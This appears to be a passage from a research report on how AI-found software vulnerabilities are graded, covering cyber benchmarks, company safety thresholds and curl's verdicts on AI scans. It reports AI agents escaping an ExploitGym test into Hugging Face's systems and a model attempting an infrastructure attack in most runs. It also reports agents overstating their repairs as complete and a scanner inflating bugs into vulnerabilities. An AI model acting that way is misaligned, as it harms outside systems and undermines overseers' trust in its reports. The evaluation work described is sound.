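F1 keeps the grader from mistaking heavy damage for crossing a trust boundary. F2, F3 and F6 make gaps visible, so the grader doesn't assume the worst case without saying so. F4a, F4b and F5 separate what the attacker gains from what the reporter speculates. F7 lets a vendor get a rating without sending a working attack to an outside model.

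The distinction between F4a and F4b is easy to overlook. A harmless demonstration might create only an empty file to prove that an attacker can run commands. The grader should rate the ability to run commands, because rating the empty file would make nearly every responsible demonstration look trivial.

Feng and colleagues tried the form on four reports with two newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 had no tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 had the CVSS specification and could run code to calculate scores. Another model, without access to the published ratings, filled in the forms.

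One report described software that let a user change an account's email address without entering the password. When Opus read the original text, it inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When it read the form instead, it still mentioned a possible takeover but scored the flaw 4.2. The form also lowered Opus's scores for two of the other reports, from 9.1 to 7.5 and from 9.8 to 7.8.

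However, an earlier version of the form for the email report included an explicit statement that the reporter claimed no takeover, and it scored 2.4. The wording of one field moved the score by 1.8 points, almost as much as switching from the report to the form. A reporter paid by severity would also soon learn which field to exaggerate.

The form can also make a model too cautious. For the flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, Haiku scored only the file that the demonstration had created and gave the flaw a 4.0. Across the four reports, the form also raised the number of ratings that Haiku marked as undetermined from 10 to 26 of 32. Some of those ratings really were undetermined, but a grader that leaves most ratings open gives the evaluator little information.

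The trial is too small to show that the form improves accuracy. Feng and colleagues had also used three of the four reports to identify the errors, so the test was easier than one on other reports would be. The form is still worth adopting as a checklist because each field requires a fact that someone can verify.

### When published ratings disagree

Graders are harder to check because not every flaw has one correct rating. The email report has two published scores, 8.1 (high) on Huntr and 3.5 (low) in the US government's database. Only the Huntr score includes the account takeover. Opus's two scores, 6.1 and 4.2, fall between the published scores, so Opus could look too lenient or too harsh depending on which one the evaluator used as the answer key. Settling the disagreement requires testing whether the takeover works on the real software, not more debate about CVSS.

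Two of the other three reports also had conflicting scores. One scored 9.3 (critical) on Huntr but 8.8 (high) in the government database. The other scored 9.4 on Huntr but 9.8 in the government database, because the government's analysts assumed that an attacker could reach the library over a network.

According to Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, academic analyses of CVEs with two severity scores found that the scores differed for more than half of them throughout the past decade, and for 70% in 2023. Some differences were large enough to change the severity level.

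A published score can also change for no stated reason. After CISA's staff rated a curl flaw 9.1, Stenberg urged them to bring it at least down to 5.3, a score he could get from the calculator. Less than ninety minutes later, the score was 3.4. Whether a model's rating matched the public record would have depended on when the record was checked.

NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw that the submitter has already scored, so evaluators will find fewer second severity ratings, and most will have to arrange their own.

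### A procedure for rating and checking

These results suggest a procedure that works for both human and AI graders.

1. Remove the finder's name and any severity rating from the report, and move the reporter's claims about consequences into a field that nobody scores.
2. Give at least two graders the report and the threat model. If the graders are models, take them from different developers, and include at least one person who has run the software.
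3. Ask each grader for the individual CVSS ratings, with the fact that supports each one. Let them answer "undetermined".
4. Record the ratings before any grader sees another's.
5. Use software to calculate the scores.
6. Compare the graders rating by rating, and have a person investigate disagreements that would change the severity level.
7. Publish the original ratings along with the final ones.

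Calculating the score with software is the easiest improvement, because the formula always gives the same score for the same ratings. This removes the arithmetic errors that Feng and colleagues found, but it doesn't correct bad ratings.

When a rating is undetermined, grading can continue if the software calculates a score for each possible answer and reports the range. If it were unclear whether the booking-page flaw needs a login, the score would be 4.3 or 5.3, which is medium either way. If it is unclear whether a flaw that requires administrator access changes Scope, the rating could be high or critical depending on the answer, so someone should find out. Feng and colleagues would also have a person review any high or critical rating that relies on a chain of further steps, a change of Scope or missing information.

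Graders should work separately because an earlier score can pull a later one towards it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate pieces of work shown with an invented low score, and the models had no reason to think it was invented. Seven gave lower ratings than they did without the score, by up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Telling a model to disregard the earlier score didn't remove the effect. In a separate test with real company data, a wrong earlier label caused a model to abandon about 10% of its correct answers.

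The effect was weakest for code review, averaging only 0.05 points, so it may be small for vulnerability reports too. But hiding the first rating is easy, and a second grader who has seen it can't give an independent opinion. Anthropic's public ledger has a useful safeguard for step 4. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding's details, including any ratings Claude and the outside firm have given by then. If the firm later revises its rating, readers can see both versions.

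Before relying on a grader, an evaluator should test it on flaws whose ratings are well established. The test should include many low-severity flaws and some bugs that give the attacker nothing, like the one on the tennis club's settings page. A grader that never rates a flaw "low" shouldn't pass, even if its overall accuracy is good. The test reports should also be unpublished if possible. When Jafarikhah and colleagues included CVE identifiers, the models' accuracy rose sharply because they recalled the published ratings instead of working them out.

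Percent agreement can overstate how well graders agree. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' data, about 84% of flaws had low attack complexity. Two graders who always answered "low" would agree every time without reading the reports. Each would also be right about 84% of the time, and GPT-5 did less than one percentage point better. A better check compares each grader with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and uses a measure of agreement that allows for chance.

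The evaluator can then publish the disagreement as part of the result. If one grader rates 40 findings as high or critical and another rates 65, the evaluator should report both numbers and identify the ratings that caused the gap. Reporting only the average, 52.5, would hide the disagreement.

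## Setting the success condition in a capability test

A capability test may run an AI agent (a model that can use tools) on hundreds of tasks, so a program usually checks whether the agent succeeded. The program looks for a particular result, such as a crash or a stolen secret. An evaluator who wants to count boundary crossings has to write a check that passes only when the agent crosses a trust boundary.

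Suppose an evaluator turns the tennis club's site into a test. If the agent passes by making the site stop responding, an agent with the secretary's password can use the settings-page bug, even though the bug gives it nothing it didn't already have. For a stricter check, the evaluator creates a second member whose phone number is a random string, gives the agent an ordinary account and asks for the string. The agent can't guess the string and the site should never reveal it to another member, so an agent that submits it has almost certainly crossed a boundary. In security contests, such a secret is called a *flag*.

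### Crashes, harmful outcomes and bounties

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes CyberGym's main success condition as reproducing the flaw by crashing the program. Test designers often use crashes because software can confirm them easily. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 memory bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found and they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were true positives, but this means only that the memory errors were real. A crash caused by a stranger's file may cross a trust boundary on a video service that promises to stay online, while a crash in a program that people run on their own files may matter little, and CyberGym's check passes both.

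The website Tech Jacks Solutions lists a CyberGym score of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks). This means the model reproduced about 1,250 known flaws, but the score doesn't show how many of them would help an attacker. The site also warns against comparing this score with those from the CyberGym paper, which used only 300 of the tasks.

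Two papers disagree about whether CyberGym tests exploitation. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) credits it with highly realistic evaluations of both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that don't test exploitation. Wang and colleagues have the better case, since the crash CyberGym requires is where exploitation starts, and some of them helped to build CyberGym.

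CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks on web applications, defines success as causing one of several harmful outcomes. This is closer to testing whether an agent crossed a trust boundary, because an outcome describes what happened to the victim, but the access the agent starts with still matters. A visitor who changes a club's database is attacking it, while the club's secretary may change it as part of the job. According to Lee and Brumley, the CVE-Bench paper reported that the best agents could exploit up to 13% of the tasks. That result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current models.

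BountyBench uses 40 web-application flaws with bounties, and has separate pass-or-fail tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching them. A bounty is some evidence that an attacker would gain from the flaw. It also weights the tasks, so an agent can't make up for missing one high-bounty flaw by finding several low-bounty ones. But the amount depends partly on how generous the company is. It also reflects the flaw rather than what the agent demonstrated, and an agent that only detects a flaw hasn't crossed a trust boundary.

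| Test | What the agent must do | Does passing require a boundary crossing? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program that has a known flaw | No |
| CVE-Bench | Cause one of a set of harmful outcomes on a web application | Yes, if the agent starts without the right to cause it |
| BountyBench | Detect, exploit or patch a flaw with a bounty attached | Only in the exploit tasks |
| KEX-bench | Make a specified change to the Linux kernel's protected state | Yes, if the agent starts as an ordinary user |
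| ExploitGym | Use a specified flaw to get a secret it has no right to read | Yes |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as it can up a ladder of five tiers | Only near the top |

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench and describes its checks, which inspect the kernel itself and do not count crashes or the agent's own reports of success.

The easier checks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This hid a large gap in the two models' ability to develop exploits, which showed up on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 included CyberGym, but CyberGym isn't one of the five tests in its July card for Claude Opus 5. Neither card includes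 CVE-Bench or BountyBench.

### ExploitGym's two conditions

ExploitGym has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs websites' scripts in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn these into an attack that runs code with rights it shouldn't have, then submit a flag it could get only that way. In the kernel tasks, even full rights inside a user namespace aren't enough to read the flag, which matches the kernel developers' own rule.

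Capturing the flag isn't sufficient. An AI judge also reads the record of the run to check that the agent used the specified vulnerability.

| Model | Flags captured | Used the specified flaw | Still worked with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

These results are from May 2026, with two hours per task. Wang and colleagues treat the middle column as the main result because it allows a controlled comparison and shows how serious a particular flaw is. The judge's verdict matters less for estimating harm, because the harm to a victim is much the same whichever flaw the attacker uses. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags through some other flaw.

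The last column matters more for harm. Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. An evaluator whose threat model specifies default settings should start from 45 rather than 157. The figure of 45 may be a slight undercount, because a second attempt at the failed tasks might have added a few successes. The two-hour limit also lowers it, because in a six-hour trial without the defences, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

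Lee and Brumley point out that the ordinary programs in ExploitGym are fuzzing harnesses. An agent that takes over a harness has crossed the boundary the testers built around it, but someone would still have to find a real application that exposes the same flaw.

The judges seem reliable. Wang and colleagues had two experts label 58 runs, and the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted an exploit that used an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview's runs, so that model's count of 157 could be slightly too high.

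ExploitGym's check requires a trust-boundary crossing, but it counts only crossings that let an attacker run code. The tennis club's booking-page flaw would score nothing because it only exposes other members' data. Wang and colleagues list this restriction among the benchmark's limitations.

A flag also doesn't show which boundary the agent crossed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions. The test wasn't meant to measure that kind of crossing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with a tempting way to attack the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried the attack in 56% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. An evaluator who uses flags needs to keep the records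 of each run and have a person, or at least a judge model, read them.

### The tiers in ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench replaces the single pass mark with five tiers. It covers 41 known V8 bugs and gives the agent the patch that fixed each one. Unlike ExploitGym's main test, it leaves V8's normal defences on, including the heap sandbox, which is meant to confine the damage from a memory bug to a limited region of memory.

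| Tier | What the agent demonstrates | Position relative to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | It reaches the faulty code | No crossing |
| 4 | It triggers the bug | No crossing |
| 3 | It controls some memory | Inside |
| 2 | It learns or changes something outside the sandbox | Outside |
| 1 | It takes control of the program | Outside |

The checks use new random values on every run, so an agent can't pass by printing an answer it saw earlier. Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges because, at this level of detail, it is critical to distinguish demonstrating a capability from claiming one.

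Lee and Brumley place the boundary between tiers 3 and 2. That is a little generous, because an agent can reach tier 2 just by leaking the program's memory addresses, which the kernel's developers would class as a weakness, not a vulnerability. Mythos Preview reached tier 2 or higher on 21 bugs and took full control on 18, so a strict grader would count between 18 and 21 boundary crossings.

Even reaching tier 1 in ExploitBench doesn't give an attacker control of a user's computer. The benchmark runs V8 on its own, whereas Chrome runs it inside a second sandbox, so Chromium's guidelines would rate the result as high severity rather than critical.

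The score also depends on whether results are counted per bug or per run. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per bug and credited everything it achieved in any of them, a fair way to find the limit of what a model can do. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses the same tiers, reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or 1. This measures how often the model succeeds, and will normally be lower for the same model.

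By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The company was worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a private version with 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Those two are the strongest evidence of its capability, because there was no published answer to include in its training data.

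### Anthropic's outcome tiers

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic grade outcomes on their own five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program's execution at tier 5. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and recorded the worst crash the model could cause.

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
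|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 (the mildest crashes) | Roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |

If the test had counted every crash, Mythos Preview would have looked a little more than twice as capable as Opus 4.6. Grading the results by tier showed that only Mythos Preview took full control of any targets, and all ten of those targets were fully patched.

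The ladder measures what happens to the program, not who gains from it. Full control crosses a trust boundary if the attacker supplies the input from outside and the program has rights that the attacker lacks. A tier 1 crash could also cross one if the service must stay online. The projects come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so each entry point needs the same check as any other library code before anyone treats the result as a danger to real users.

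Carlini and colleagues also compared how well the models could exploit known flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had found those flaws itself, so a test that measured only whether models could find flaws would have missed nearly all of this difference.

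### A second exploit after the first has failed

Tests of repair also need a success condition. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) shows why blocking the original exploit isn't enough.

The researchers tested AI agents in five nonpublic environments, each consisting of a program, its setup and a set of tests. Four involved real flaws that the researchers had investigated, and they constructed the fifth. Some of the real flaws were still unpatched, with no public advisory or fix for an agent to look up. Deterministic graders, programs that always give the same verdict on the same evidence, set the scores without any AI judge.

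In one experiment, agents took turns attacking and defending the same software. Heldt and colleagues looked at intervals between tests when the code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of 524 such intervals, about 18%, at least one other exploit succeeded. The intervals aren't independent and include half-finished repairs, so 18% isn't the failure rate of finished repairs. But the result does show that software can pass a test with one exploit and still be open to attack.

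The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted changed code. This figure needs careful interpretation because the attacker could read the new code and also won automatically if the repair broke the program. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one of them, they confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit and that the attacker then got around the repair.

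It makes sense to grade a repair by whether it enforces the trust boundary, rather than by whether it stops one particular exploit. If the tennis club's site blocks one kind of request for other members' phone numbers but still answers another, the boundary can still be crossed. The evaluator should try several routes across it and also check that members can still book courts.

That last check matters because software that doesn't work is hard to exploit. When Heldt and colleagues tested 41 of their own checks from one task, seven accepted a broken version of the program, although a separate check rejected it. A deterministic grader can be consistently wrong, so evaluators should test theirs on a vulnerable version, a repaired one and a broken one before they use it.

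The agents' own reports were not a reliable measure of success. Among repairs with known scores in the nonpublic environments, agents described 12 as complete, but nine of those earned less than full marks.

Attack scored higher than repair in three environments, and repair scored higher in two. The widest gap was 0.603 for attack and 0.083 for repair. Repairs had to keep the program working and attacks didn't, so the comparison doesn't measure the attacker's advantage. Heldt and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't on the same scale.

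### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also use cyber tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the level called Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels" without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets when given a high-level goal.

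So the Critical threshold requires both severe vulnerabilities and hardened targets. A thousand crashes in obscure programs wouldn't meet it. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release on 3 September.

OpenAI's evidence fits parts of the threshold better than others.

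| Part of the threshold | Evidence that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits | Astra found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks |
| Hardened systems | The targets included a hardened browser and a hardened operating system |
| Many systems | The expert tests cover one browser and one operating system |
| All severity levels | No breakdown by severity |
| No human intervention | Experts led the assessments, and the account doesn't specify how much they helped |

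The expert tests are good examples of demonstrated trust boundary crossings because OpenAI states where the attacker started and what they gained. In the browser, an attacker who got someone to open a web page could run commands on that person's computer. In the operating system, an ordinary user became root. ExploitBench is further from the threshold because it supplies a known flaw and its patch, so it measures whether a model can exploit a hardened target but not whether the model can find the flaw.

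OpenAI's conclusion still looks reasonable. A company would be taking a strange risk if it waited for proof on "many" systems before adding safeguards, while adding them unnecessarily would mostly be an inconvenience.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have an equivalent cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the order of Anthropic's November system card, which puts cyber tests in their own section after the evaluations for the policy. Anthropic's cyber tests, which include Firefox, ExploitBench and the five-tier ladder, cover both severity and hardened targets, but the company hasn't published what result would trigger a particular decision.

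The cards compare models with each other. Anthropic's September card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. The July card is more informative for a grader because it separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, which a single cyber score would not do. It reports that Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

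### Should flaws that cross no boundary count?

The argument for excluding bugs that don't cross a trust boundary is that people use test scores to estimate harm. In ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 bugs but didn't get past the sandbox on any of them. Somebody who read "24 vulnerabilities exploited" would expect an attacker with that model to do a lot of damage. Bugs that don't cross a boundary are also easier to find in bulk, so rewarding them encourages agents to file as many as possible.

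The argument for keeping the lower tiers is that a test of crossings alone can't tell most models apart. Neither Opus 4.7 nor MiniMax M2.7 got past the sandbox on any of the bugs, but Opus 4.7 gained control of memory on 12, while MiniMax M2.7 triggered only six and never gained control of any memory. A test that scored both models at zero would hide this difference in skill. It would also give little warning before models started taking over browsers, because successive models could climb from tier 5 to tier 3 with no change in the score. Mougan and colleagues list sensitivity to changes in performance among the requirements for a useful evaluation.

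A bug may also look harmless only because nobody has found a way to exploit it. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 began with an input that crashed a debugging build of V8 but caused only an ordinary error in the release version. It still found a way to take control of the release version. An evaluator who had rejected the original report would have missed a serious flaw. The attack failed with V8's defences switched on, though, so it would also have been wrong to count the bug as a vulnerability in the default configuration.

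Both sides are right about the use they have in mind, but using one number to measure both harm and skill causes problems.

### Reporting two results

An evaluator can measure both harm and skill from the same runs by recording how far each attempt got. The harm result counts trust boundary crossings from the attacker's stated starting position in the default configuration. The skill result records what the agent achieved, whether or not anyone would gain from it, and what help it received. In ExploitBench, tier 4 can be used to measure skill at triggering known bugs, and tier 2 to measure harm.

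| Model | Skill: bugs triggered, of 41 | Harm: bugs that got past the sandbox, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 |

The harm column addresses the concern about inflation. GPT-5.5 triggered almost three-quarters as many bugs as Mythos Preview but got past the sandbox on less than a tenth as many. The skill column preserves the difference between Opus 4.7 and MiniMax. Adding the columns together would count some bugs twice, because every bug in the harm column is also in the skill column.

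A company will advertise whichever number suits it, but a reader who has both can at least notice. The evaluator can make selective reporting harder by choosing the two definitions of success before the runs and printing the results side by side with the same denominator.

An agent should not be able to raise its skill score by reporting hundreds of trivial crashes. A fixed set of bugs prevents this. In an open-ended search, where the agent chooses what to report, the evaluator would have to weight each bug by how thoroughly other people had already searched the code, or at least publish that information.

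An agent gets no credit in either column for recognising that a bug is harmless. Wang and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early in ExploitGym because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit. Some of those judgments may have been correct, since some tasks have no known working exploit, but all were scored as failures. An evaluator could add tasks modelled on the tennis club's settings page, where the right answer is that the attacker gains nothing, and give credit for that answer in the skill result. An agent that calls every bug exploitable would then lose points.

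## A worked record: curl's verdicts on two batches of AI findings

Outside a test, a program's maintainers usually decide whether a finding counts. Few explain their decisions as openly as the team behind the file-transfer tool curl. Its library, libcurl, has an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars and games. The project publishes every vulnerability report it has handled, including those it rejected. In 2026 it received two batches of findings from Anthropic's AI systems, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote up the verdicts.

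### How curl reaches a verdict

Under curl's published policy, the project's security team investigates each report, accepts or rejects it, and explains any rejection. The team rates an accepted flaw low, medium, high or critical. A low rating means the flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger. If the code misbehaves but the team sees no security problem, it calls the finding "just a bug" and fixes it without assigning a CVE.

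Several entries in the policy's long exclusion list are based on whether the flaw lets an attacker do more than they already could. A malicious server that can crash curl usually gains nothing, because it could already ruin the transfer by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data. Someone who can trick a user into running a particular curl command could have tricked them into running a worse one. If the attacker is already on the user's machine, the team is stricter about accepting the flaw but doesn't rule it out.

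The team also rejects some flaws because they are so unlikely to matter, which Stenberg describes as "lower than LOW" in *a CVE dispute* (2026). So when curl calls something just a bug, it may cross no trust boundary, or it may cross one in circumstances that almost nobody will encounter. An evaluator counting boundary crossings can't treat these two cases alike.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May

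Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he accepted Anthropic's offer to give open-source projects access to its Mythos model. The access never arrived, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him. The report, which he received on 6 May 2026, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The phrase amused him because the AI system had done the confirming.

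After some hours of investigation, curl's security team accepted one of the report's five claimed vulnerabilities. Three were false positives because the library's documentation already described the shortcomings. The team called the remaining one just a bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not claimed to be vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

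The accepted flaw involves connections that curl keeps open for later transfers to reuse. With some older protocols, including those for email, a new transfer could reuse a connection that had different encryption settings. An application that asked for strict checks on a server's identity might therefore get a connection made without them. curl is responsible for enforcing those settings, so the flaw counts as a vulnerability.

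curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) rates it low. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) gives it 4.8, or medium, and assumes an attacker on the network who needs no account but faces difficult conditions and can read or change only a little data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) lists it at 8.1, or high, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8286* calls it important. The scan's only accepted vulnerability was therefore a minor discovery or a serious one, depending on whose rating a reader happens to look up.

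### Forty-five findings in November

At the end of October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, an opt-in service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The scanner rated one of them medium and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

The maintainers confirmed five, including the medium one, which they downgraded to low. They judged 36 to be just bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The fix proposed in the last finding would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the very vulnerability the finding described.

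| Verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS-Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Just a bug | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| No fault in the code | 3 (60%) | 3 (6.7%) |
| Wrong, with a harmful fix | 0 | 1 (2.2%) |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

Of the 45 November findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

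Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Stenberg writes that AI had some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months, so the 43% shouldn't be read as the rate for humans working without AI. The rates may differ because people usually choose which of their tools' findings to submit, whereas the scanner's 45 findings arrived all at once. If so, part of the gap reflects the weak findings that people discarded.

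An 11% confirmation rate isn't unusual for curl, though it is below the project's average for 2026. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, from around 2022, Stenberg counted 129 reports over two years, of which 17 (13%) were vulnerabilities. In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week of examining curl and reported 22 issues. The curl team confirmed one, or 4.5%, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The 4.5% is only roughly comparable, because the 22 issues varied in severity and the engineer may not have presented them all as vulnerabilities.

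### What decided individual verdicts

The three false positives in the Mythos scan were shortcomings that applications, rather than libcurl, have to handle. libcurl's developers promise security only to applications that use the library as its documentation describes. They trust the application by design, so its developer is responsible for handling any documented shortcoming. They acknowledge in their policy that people can disagree about what the documentation means, and that they sometimes end up accepting such a report.

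In the dispute that Stenberg wrote about, the access an attacker would already need mattered most. A reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong certificate for a server, but only if the server's name had a form that DNS can't look up. To make curl connect to such a name, an attacker would in most cases need privileges on the victim's own machine. The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to assign a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which decided the dispute for the CVE Program. MITRE contacted the project three times about its reasons for refusing, and agreed with them on 24 June 2026.

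The official decision cites the fact that an attacker would need privileged local access, while Stenberg's account puts more weight on the series of unlikely conditions. An attacker with that access could probably do worse damage without curl, so they gain almost nothing from the flaw. The unlikely conditions are a different kind of reason, because they make a gain rarer without making it smaller.

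*Not a Security Issue* describes AI scanners that read curl's policy and downgraded their own findings based on it. One was a fault in code that handles form data given on the command line. Whoever types the command already controls what curl does, so they gain nothing from the fault.

By contrast, the team accepted that a flaw in how curl looks up stored passwords was a vulnerability. If a user named one account at a site, curl could use the password of a different account there. curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity. The flaw crosses the boundary between two accounts, but the password goes only to the site it belongs to, which probably helps explain the rating.

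The policy's wording can matter as much as the type of flaw. curl doesn't count a *busy-loop*, in which the program uses all of a processor's time without making progress, as a vulnerability if the loop eventually ends. Stenberg's *Release presentation* for June 2026 includes a busy-loop among the low-severity vulnerabilities, which may be consistent with the policy because the exclusion doesn't cover a loop that never ends. A grader who remembered only that "curl excludes busy-loops" might have rejected the finding.

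### A higher bar for low severity

Between the two batches, the curl team raised its threshold for rating a flaw low severity. Stenberg writes that the team now sets aside more issues that seem "too ridiculous or unlikely". Many AI-assisted reports describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, or faults so obvious that any application's developer would notice them at once. Each CVE also prompts security teams around the world to update curl.

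The maintainers were exhausted too. They took no vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that this break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers also discussed dismissing every low-severity report, but Stenberg expected that someone else would then assign the CVEs.

The scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings low, so nearly the whole batch lay close to the threshold that had moved. If the old standard would have counted just four of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, the confirmation rate would have been nine in 45, or 20%, the same as for the Mythos scan. Stenberg says the standard shifted slightly, and a slight shift could easily account for four findings.

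It is much less likely to explain the gap between 80% and 43%. For that, the old standard would have had to admit about 17 of the 36, and the confirmation rate would have been 49%. The scanner probably overstated its findings more than the people who usually report to curl, but these totals are not enough to work out by how much.

The fall from 20% to 11% is even weaker evidence about the scanners. If 11% of a system's findings were vulnerabilities, it would still get at least one accepted in about 45% of batches of five. Verdicts on borderline findings are also unstable. One Friday in April, the team confirmed a vulnerability and then retracted it as just a bug, as Stenberg mentions in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In a batch of 45, one such reversal changes the rate by 2.2 percentage points.

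A better comparison would regrade all 50 findings under one dated version of the policy, without telling the graders which batch each came from. This is feasible because Stenberg published the full Mythos report in July, and the November findings are public issues on GitHub. The graders could also separate bugs that cross no boundary from bugs that cross one only in far-fetched circumstances, which curl puts under the same label.

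The share of findings that identify a real problem is less sensitive to the change, because a flaw moved from "low" to "just a bug" is still a real problem. Two of the Mythos scan's five findings identified one, as did 41 of OSS-Scanner's 45. Five findings are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the count excludes the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the Mythos report, which the team mostly agreed with.

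### How much curl's earlier audits explain

In May, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools curl had already used. Others replied that curl was simply very secure, as SecurityWeek reported in *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*.

They had a point, because before the scan, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. curl had also been through years of fuzzing and several paid audits. Stenberg says the earlier tools had many more easy bugs to find, and he expects any project using such tools for the first time to find a huge number of flaws. curl is therefore a poor guide to most of the 680 projects in which Anthropic (2026) had disclosed flaws by 2 November.

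curl still had vulnerabilities to find. Its June release fixed 18, four of medium severity and 14 of low, and only one came from the Mythos scan. At least three of the others were memory-safety vulnerabilities, although the scan had found none of that kind. curl doesn't treat flaws in unreleased code as vulnerabilities, and its previous release came out a week before the Mythos report arrived, so those three were almost certainly in the code that Mythos examined. The earlier audits help explain why the flaws were hard to find, but not why other people found so many that the scan missed. A different prompt or a longer search might have caught them, so the result is a weak measure of what the model could do.

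OSS-Scanner had found a more serious flaw before the November email. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of somebody uploading a file to it. The server starts with no rights on that computer, so running code there would be a clear gain for an attacker. curl rated the flaw high, a level it had given to only two other published flaws since 2021, and shortened its release schedule to get the fix out. The team didn't rate it critical because an attack would need many conditions to hold at once and would most likely just crash the program. The 45 findings don't include this flaw because Anthropic had reported it seven weeks earlier, so anyone who judged the scanner by that batch alone would think it finds only trivial things.

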